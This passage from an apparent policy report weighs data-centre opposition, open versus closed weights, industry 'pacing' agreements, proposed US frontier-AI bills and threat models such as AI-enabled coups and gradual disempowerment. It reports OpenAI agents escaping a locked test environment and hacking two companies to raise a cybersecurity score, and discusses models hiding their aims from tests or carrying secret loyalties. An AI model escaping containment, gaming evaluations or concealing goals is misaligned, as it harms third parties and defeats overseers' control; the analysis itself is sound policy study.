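Masley thinks this is roughly what happened. He blames years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them misleading, and gives three reasons to doubt that data centres are a stand-in. Americans mostly like the companies that build them, with only 5% strongly disapproving of Google and 8% of Amazon. They are also happy to have Amazon's warehouses nearby. The share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, while support for data centres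 has collapsed. Masley admits that his conclusion would be convenient for him and that he could be wrong.

Masley's evidence works well against the idea that people want to punish Amazon, but less well against the idea that they distrust what companies will do with AI. A customer can be grateful for fast deliveries and still have that worry. Masley also notes that people like AI data centres less than ordinary ones, which suggests that AI matters to some of them, although they may just expect an AI data centre to be bigger.

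In an experiment within Clark and Halsey's survey of 2,247 voters, everyone read how much water and electricity a large data centre used in a month. Some also read a comparison, for example that the water would supply seven golf courses. The comparisons made little difference to opposition. This might mean that resources weren't the real issue, but the evidence is weak because some of the comparisons were not very reassuring, such as that the electricity would power 100,000 homes.

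Comments at public meetings can't settle the question either. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, analysed 1,707 local government meetings and found that land use and electricity came up most often. But they had no category for complaints about AI itself or distrust of technology companies. Residents also have reason to lead with complaints that a council can act on, so someone worried about AI misalignment might talk about traffic instead.

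The University of Virginia survey helps explain why both theories seem plausible. It asked people how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their view, and nearly 80% of opponents said that all five had. So most opponents say AI influenced them when asked about it, but few mention it unprompted.

The most likely explanation is that most opponents do care about bills and water, and that their opinion of AI affects how much they will put up with. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might accept a noisy building in return, but a neighbour who expects AI to take his job has no reason to. This fits Clark and Halsey's finding that regular AI users were about 20% more supportive of data centres, though other differences between users and non-users could also explain it. Such opponents object to the data centre itself, not to AI through it, but cheaper electricity might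 not be enough to win them over.

### Which concessions would split the coalitions?

The table shows who might be satisfied by four concessions and leave, judging by the reasons people have given.

| Concession | Opponents of data centres who might leave | Signatories of the superintelligence statement who might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper local power | Residents worried mainly about bills | None |
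| Better safety tests | Few | People like Russell, if the tests were convincing |
| Public ownership | People who object to technology companies' power and profits | People like Gordon-Levitt, if the new owner didn't chase profits |
| A ban | Most local opponents, if it covered their area | People who fear only superintelligence, but not those who dislike today's AI |

Politicians have started by addressing complaints about power bills. President Trump had technology companies sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to pay for their own electricity, and Oregon passed a law making large data centres pay their share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Opposition has grown anyway, but this isn't a fair test of the concession, because the pledge came too late to stop bills from rising in the region where data centres have strained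 the grid most.

The University of Virginia researchers asked everyone who didn't already support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million. People who would accept $10,000 probably don't think AI is wrong in itself. The 22% may include people who do, but also people who distrust any company that offers them money and some who were bargaining. The rebate was hypothetical, so these answers may not match what people would accept if the money were real.

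A company facing a mixed coalition doesn't have to satisfy everyone. If it wins over the residents who are worried about bills, those who object to AI may be too few to stop the project. This would be a reasonable settlement for the residents, who would get what they asked for, but those who object to AI would lose their allies and gain nothing.

### Is it better to stay vague?

The main argument for staying vague about reasons is that it attracts more people. The Statement on Superintelligence would probably have lost some conservatives if it had blamed capitalism, and some scientists if it had called superintelligence a sin. Leaving both claims out is not dishonest. New York's bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, and nobody expected all the legislators who supported it to have the same reason.

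Stix and Maas write that researchers lose credibility with politicians if they seem like rival interest groups. Luccioni and LaCroix note that many laws define AI vaguely on purpose, so that they will still apply when the technology changes.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that policies meant to govern "AI" are bound to fail because the word doesn't refer to one kind of technology. A law can mention AI in its title and still say exactly what it covers. Hochul's order applies to data centres above a certain size, however "AI" is defined.

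Stix and Maas acknowledge other drawbacks. People who avoid discussing their reasons don't know when their agreement will break down. They may also settle for one policy when an open argument would have led them all to prefer another. Stix and Maas think the worst result is an agreement on a broad principle such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy. The Future of Life Institute's later work could run into this problem. In March 2026 it announced that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had agreed on a set of "pro-human" principles, which are harder to turn into law than a ban.

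Vague support can also mislead the people who rely on it. Masley, who also worries about AI safety, warns other campaigners not to assume that the anger about data centres is really about their own cause. A senator who took that anger as a mandate to stop superintelligence might find that her voters lost interest once their electricity bills fell.

Vague reasons therefore harm a coalition less than a vague measure does. New York's moratorium is precise about what it forbids, so its supporters could back it without agreeing on their reasons, but only for a while. The order lasts a year, and the state is using that time to write rules for new data centres. Strict limits on water, noise and costs to households would satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters. Those who object to AI or to the "tech oligarchs" would then have to explain why a data centre that meets those limits should still not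 open.

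## Which policies follow from which objection?

The officials writing New York's data centre rules have to decide which objections to address, because few rules could address them all. An in-principle objection supports banning a practice. A performance objection supports tests and standards. An institutional objection supports outside oversight, antitrust action or public ownership, and an amplification objection supports limits on particular users and uses. Politicians often choose a remedy for a different objection from the one raised, which can leave the objector worse off.

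### Remedies that don't fit

Suppose voters believe that no machine should sentence a criminal, and parliament responds by making sentencing software pass an accuracy test. The test doesn't address the voters' objection. It also helps the companies that sell the software, because they can now tell every court that the government has approved it.

Banning a technology permanently because it doesn't work well yet is a mistake. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If a city had banned the cars when they were more dangerous than human drivers and never lifted the ban, some of its residents would now be dying in avoidable crashes. A safety standard would have kept the cars off the road only until they met it.

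A law that makes technology companies test their models for safety may not address the objection of a worker who thinks those companies have too much power. The companies could pass every test and be as powerful as before, or more so if smaller competitors couldn't afford the testing. Breaking up the companies would address her objection better, but it might alarm a colleague who fears that someone will lose control of an advanced AI, because six companies in a race may take more risks than two.

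Public ownership can backfire on someone with an amplification objection. Suppose she fears that the government will use AI to track its critics. Nationalising an AI company would give the government the model and remove a supplier that might have refused to help. She needs a law that forbids the tracking, whoever owns the software.

### Few developers or many?

People who fear AI's dangerous capabilities often want a few licensed developers with *closed* models, which run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. This conflicts with what people often want if they fear corporate or state power over AI, which is many developers and open-weight models that anyone can download.

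The best argument for closed models is that nobody can recall published weights. Suppose a company discovers in March that its model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the model is closed, the company can block such requests that day or shut the model down. If it published the weights in January, thousands of people may have copies, and some will know how to retrain the model so that it stops refusing.

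The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. A developer can't do that to copies on other people's computers, so unless the final law exempted such copies, it could in effect ban openly releasing the weights of the strongest models.

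Advocates of openness argue that if only a few developers were licensed, they would decide what a hospital pays for AI and which questions a journalist's chatbot refuses to answer. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, warns that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. With open weights, a customer can keep using a model after its developer raises the price or goes bankrupt, and a researcher can look for faults without the developer's permission.

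An invented calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of being willing to exploit its customers. One careless developer is enough for a catastrophe, so with *n* independent developers the annual risk is 1 − 0.98^*n*. Customers are trapped only if every developer is willing to exploit them, which has a probability of 0.2^*n*.

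| Developers | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance that customers have nowhere to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 45% | Almost zero |

On these figures, going from one company to three removes most of the danger of exploitation, and going from three to 30 mainly adds danger of catastrophe. The figures overstate the case for a small group, because real developers aren't independent. Three companies with the same investors may well exploit their customers together. Thirty companies that copy each other's safety methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one fails is lower than 45%.

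The table also covers only abuse by companies. A government that wants to abuse AI needs just one willing supplier, and having more developers makes it easier to find one. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to its competitors. With a good enough open-weight model, a government doesn't need any supplier's consent. Dissidents can use the same model without a company watching them, but a government can afford far more computers to run it on. Open weights are therefore a better response to corporate power than to government power.

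Some designs combine the two approaches. A government could allow open weights below some level of capability and require stronger models to stay closed until defences caught up with them. It could also license several frontier developers instead of one, enforce antitrust law against them, and make them give outside researchers access. One of the developers could be public, like those behind the Swiss model Apertus.

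Any such design needs someone to set the level, and foreign developers could ignore it. Schneier on Security cites China's open-weight models as evidence that keeping AI as a national secret is futile. Amodei would respond with strict controls on exporting chips to China, better security for model weights, and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Even if these measures delayed China's developers by only months, the delay could protect people, but only if software companies used it to fix the flaws that a new model had learned to exploit.

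### The employees' letter and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment onto the internet that month and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

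A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supports building the tools early because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down may find it too late to coordinate.

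The companies need coordination because they face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it can take the other's customers if the other slows down and avoid losing its own if the other races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, replied, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". The next morning, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

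Sacks's reply is reasonable if a company only wants to slow itself down, but a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. If the companies slow down together, they risk breaking the law. On 18 September, six days after Sacks's reply, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

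There is some reason to suspect that a safety agreement is a cartel, because the two can look much the same. In both, the members agree to produce less than they could, each is tempted to cheat, and the arrangement works best when somebody punishes cheats. Competitors have abused such agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. Subscribers also lose something when they pay the same price for a model that improves more slowly, even if the slowdown makes them safer.

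The terms of an agreement between the companies, and who enforces it, would help distinguish a safety measure from a way of making money. The profit motive would be a poor explanation for an agreement that covers only dangerous training runs, binds the companies that sign it as strictly as newcomers, and ends when safety tests improve, but a good one if the agreement also covers prices or customers. It would be safer for a public agency to set the limit. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government for a law, even one that would benefit them, so the employees' request to Washington is legally safer than a private deal between their employers would be.

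Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies, for example, that they may share the results of a safety test but not their release dates. Guidance wouldn't stop a company from breaking a promise to slow down.

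### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation instead of promises. He still opposed pausing AI, which he thought would be infeasible and would deprive people of its benefits. He proposed five rules for frontier companies:

- They would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
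- Government agencies, or organisations with a government licence, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under this plan, the government could block a model's release and even its training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls these two powers together close to a licence to train. He reports that Amodei would base the overall limit on what models can do rather than on how much computing power companies use, so that a company could move faster by making its models safer.

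Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's charge is an institutional objection to the company that wrote the proposal. It could be right even if every danger Amodei describes is real, because frontier companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a newcomer can't.

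A confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress provides some evidence for the charge. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and suspects that Anthropic's business interests won.

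The November plan is much harder to explain as self-interest. An official could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", with no minimum number of deaths required. States could still pass stricter laws in most cases, and companies that obeyed the rules could still be sued. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Fourteen days is far shorter than 60 to 90, but longer than the law requires.

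Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to ruin the company. But one morning's trading is poor evidence of anything, including the capture a cynic might see in it.

Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who distrust the companies may want strict rules or none, depending on whether they expect the companies to end up controlling the regulators. Congress can reduce that risk by aiming the expensive duties at the largest developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules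 for advanced AI* (2026).

### Who could stop a model?

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ over who tests the models and what standard they must meet. The White House has taken a voluntary approach. AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and its task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

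| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | A government agency, before training or release | Officials favour some companies, or rarely act |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary, advised by government evaluators inside companies | The secretary ignores the evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Private verifiers pass a dangerous model |
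| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government, with no binding federal safety standards | Officials and companies can't agree on what counts as dangerous |
| White House accord | Mainly the company itself | The company ignores its auditor |

The accord requires the most public trust in the companies. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to the auditors and to internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company could release a model even after an honest auditor warned that it was dangerous. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger everyone.

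OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would raise the limits only as safeguards are shown to work. But as Parekh points out, they don't name anyone to enforce the limits. If a company decided that its safeguards were good enough, nobody else could overrule it.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other campaign groups demanded that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, and state laws that Congress couldn't weaken. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to this list. One of its sponsors said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For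 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't contain binding standards, which were the groups' main demand.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. This suits people who distrust the government's technical ability, but it matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator might still go easy on a company that could hire somebody else next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of mortgage investments and gave top ratings to many bad ones.

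Government evaluators avoid that problem but can fail in other ways. Parekh compares Amodei's evaluators to bank supervisors, who work on site. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had seen problems there but had not acted forcefully enough. Similarly, evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI could report a dangerous model to an official who is too cautious to act.

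Officials could also use the power to block models too eagerly. The Commerce Secretary answers to the president, and in August Judge Lin ruled that the Trump administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. An administration with that power could have kept Anthropic's next model off the market instead, and called that a safety decision. This is an amplification objection to the regulator. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but a company that takes a year to overturn a block in court may already have lost its customers.

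A mistaken decision to block a model is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to allow one. If the government blocks a safe model, people go without its benefits until someone corrects the error. If it allows a company to publish the weights of a dangerous one, nobody can undo the release. This supports giving officials an emergency power that expires quickly unless a judge renews it, but not letting them block a company for as long as they like.

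The SAFE AI draft protects best against misplaced trust because it doesn't rely on the secretary alone. States could pass stricter laws, as they could under the other two bills. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the secretary ignored a warning and a developer's AI agents then hacked a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer. A lawsuit would come too late for the patients, but the prospect of one gives developers a reason to be careful. Liability works badly for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

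Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to stay involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use this to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so the secretary's emergency orders would be the main protection until then. Any of the bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

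### Do pauses miss the point?

Schneier on Security holds that pauses and government screening miss the social problems behind AI. It instead recommends structural reforms such as higher taxes on profits, strict antitrust enforcement, making companies pay for the environmental damage they cause, and a legal duty for companies to serve people beyond their main shareholders, none of which is specific to AI.

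A slowdown leaves the same companies owning the same models. It might strengthen the leading companies if newcomers run out of money while they wait.

But structural reform is slow. The US Justice Department filed its antitrust suit over Google's search business in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. A reform that might arrive in 2032 doesn't address the fear that an AI will help a terrorist make a virus next year. Structural reform also wouldn't have prevented an accident like OpenAI's in July, because a company that paid higher taxes and served its community could still have run a careless test.

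Emergency powers and waiting periods suit harms that could be sudden and irreversible, while taxes and antitrust law suit harms that build up over years, such as growing inequality. A government could use both kinds of remedy, as long as politicians didn't treat a slowdown as a substitute for reform. They will be tempted to, because a waiting period for a handful of companies is easier to pass than a new tax system.

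Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of thinking that sufficiently capable AI will transform society by itself. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down, while others try to protect existing professions and organisations from any disruption. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they want people to use it to reform institutions.

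Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines. An enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic will reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay but think we should also ask whether regulators could make testing faster and still protect patients, perhaps through more use of computer simulations.

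Their main defence against AI's dangers is *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence and want it to become central, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer regardless of whether the attacker used an open or closed model, or whether the Commerce Secretary was honest. Resilience therefore depends less than any of the bills on trusting one person to stop a model.

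This approach depends on having enough time. Kapoor and colleagues believe human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. If AI soon automates AI research, hospitals and regulators may not be able to adapt fast enough, and the case for a speed limit becomes much stronger.

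Resilience also works better against accidents and criminals than against a deployer that acts within the law. Backup computers won't help someone whose government buys her location records and has an AI search them. She needs a law that forbids the search and a court willing to enforce it.

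## What do researchers' threat models assume about institutions?

Researchers who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have to make assumptions about how fast companies will develop AI and whether governments can slow them down, but they don't always state these assumptions. Both factors affect how long hospitals, courts and regulators have to adapt. Two researchers who agree about how AI works can still disagree about how dangerous it is if one expects companies and governments to behave better than the other does.

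### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers often divide AI's dangers into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the way people use it.

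One of their examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

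Incentives can also lead to harm when a technology works properly and nobody misuses it. Some historians think railways contributed to the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

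They suggest asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. By this test the Uber crash is a mixed case. The pedestrian would probably have survived if those engineers had left the brake on, but another team under the same pressure might have turned it off.

Structural risks make it hard to classify an objection by imagining a better deployer. A careful company that replaced a reckless one would face the same competitors and might have to cut the same corners. An objection to that competition is institutional, but no single institution is at fault.

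### Counting the causes

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of the dangers that researchers, companies and governments have listed. Its December 2025 update added nine documents and about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe the result, which covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the 1,480 risks they could classify by cause, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. The other 21% came from the interaction between the two or had no clear source. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

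The database records which risks these documents mention, but doesn't estimate how likely or severe they are. An AI that exterminated humanity and a chatbot that gave bad legal advice would each count once, so its counts don't show that AI causes slightly more of the danger than people do.

The percentages also depend on the source documents' wording. A single researcher coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and followed the document's wording without guessing what was meant. If one document warned that "hiring software rejects qualified women" and another that "employers use hiring software without checking it for bias", a coder would probably attribute the first risk to AI and the second to people, although both could describe the same company. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks as they did.

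Even a perfectly reliable count wouldn't show how much researchers worry about institutions, because the category for people includes both lone fraudsters and governments that spy on their citizens. The database's other classification, by type of harm, is more useful because it has separate entries for competition between developers, failures of governance and the centralisation of power.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI together, but they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. In the Uber case, the car's vision system detected the pedestrian in time but the brake was off, which a stricter standard for vision systems would not have changed.

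### The institutional premises in a misalignment argument

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a standard argument about misalignment and is unusually open about its assumptions. It goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself and become much smarter than any person.
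2. Such an AI may have aims that no human overseer shares.
3. People may be unable to constrain it.
4. Competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.
5. So humanity may not survive unless it prepares much better.

The second and third premises are about the technology, while the first and fourth are about companies. The conclusion also assumes that companies will carry on after serious warnings and that governments will fail to stop them in time, though people often leave these assumptions unstated.

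Some evidence supports these assumptions about institutions, and some contradicts them. For example, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt | Anthropic postponed training its next model by two months |
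| They ignore warnings | They were still trying to speed up after OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026 | OpenAI paused its model training after the hack |
| Governments are slow | The United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI by December 2026 | Congress had three serious proposals |

Any of these premises could prove false even if alignment made no progress. The consequences of a misaligned AI depend partly on its deployer, just as the consequences of a false match depend partly on the police who receive it. If a company found signs of deception in a test and stopped, its model would still be misaligned, but there might be no catastrophe. Stopping in time may be difficult, though, since OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment.

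Some people who fear misalignment would say that the premises about institutions hardly matter. If a superintelligent AI could hide its aims from every test, it would fool a patient public laboratory and a hurried company alike. That objection is purely technological, but Benton's argument relies on the companies' behaviour. It therefore gives some support to Chiang's view that companies are what people should worry about, without implying that superintelligence is imaginary.

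### Two researchers with the same technical views

An invented example shows how much the institutional premises can matter. Two researchers both think AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies race, and a 3% chance if they don't. The first thinks there is an 80% chance of a race:

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 3% = 12.6%

The second thinks the chance of a race is only 20%:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.4%

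The first researcher's estimate is more than twice the second's, although they agree completely about the technology. The totals alone don't show this agreement, so they might mislead someone into thinking that the first researcher knew something alarming about AI. Another experiment on a language model might do nothing to bring the researchers closer together. They would learn more from studying how often rival companies and governments have restrained themselves.

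Now add a third researcher, who also puts the overall risk at 12.6% but thinks it is the same with or without a race.

| Researcher | Risk in a race | Risk without a race | Chance of a race | Overall risk | Reduction if a treaty prevented the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 3% | 80% | 12.6% | 9.6 points |
| Second | 15% | 3% | 20% | 5.4% | 2.4 points |
| Third | 12.6% | 12.6% | Any | 12.6% | None |

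The first and third researchers would give a journalist the same number, but only the first would have much reason to campaign for the treaty. The third would want a solution to misalignment, or for nobody to build the AI.

Real estimates are harder to divide up. Races vary in intensity, and the 15% figure already includes assumptions about how careful the racing companies would be. The chance of a race can also depend on the technology. Early, visible failures by misaligned systems would give companies and governments good reason to slow down, but there would be no such warning if the systems behaved well until they were powerful. Two people might therefore disagree about how likely a race is because they disagree about whether an AI can hide its aims.

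### Coups with obedient AI

An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would satisfy someone worried only about misalignment, but it could be very dangerous if the user wanted to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set out this threat model in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

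The argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to take control and officials to run things afterwards, and enough of them may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. The paper describes three ways in which a small group might get such AI to serve it:

- A head of state could order the armed forces to deploy AI that is openly loyal to him personally.
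- Insiders at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty to them, which would spread as the government and army installed the models.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

This is the amplification objection to autonomous weapons, extended to the whole government. It gets stronger as AI becomes more capable and more obedient. Its institutional premises are that some leader or executive would try to seize power and that courts, legislatures and rivals would fail to stop the attempt. The first has plenty of historical support. The second is more doubtful in a country with strong institutions, although those institutions also depend on people who would carry out a judge's order.

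One objection is that a coup requires physical force, and armies still rely mainly on people. Building enough autonomous weapons to replace them would take years, and the preparations would be hard to hide. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could soon stage a coup with its own weapons. It is a weaker objection to the risk of secret loyalties, because an army might openly buy the weapons for its own defence without knowing whom they would obey.

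Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. If several companies and government agencies had equally good systems, they could use them to detect and resist a plot. But this depends on nobody getting far ahead. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a company with a few months' lead might have much better systems than everyone else.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. Few people would be left to stop it if it turned out to have aims of its own, because the plotters would have removed those who might have refused their orders. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could cause the catastrophe Benton fears.

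The paper's remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and sharing the most powerful systems among several institutions. Governments might resist the first remedy, since the D.C. Circuit has already cited Claude's built-in restrictions in ruling against Anthropic. A coup is illegal, so refusing to assist one should be compatible with "any lawful use", but during a constitutional crisis each side usually claims to be acting lawfully.

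### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires neither a coup nor a sudden rebellion by AI. Their argument has six steps, which in simplified form are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems depend on human work and thought.
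3. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence over the systems.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to resist in the others.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Governments are the clearest example. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them, while using the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

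This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that refuses to replace its accountants with AI may lose to a competitor that replaces them, and a government may automate its army because it fears its neighbours. Life could also seem good for a long time. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people keep their wealth and enjoy better public services while their share of economic and political power shrinks. In the extreme version, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

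The central premise about institutions is that governments and markets serve people largely because they need people. Norway is a partial counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was already one when it found the oil. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed them.

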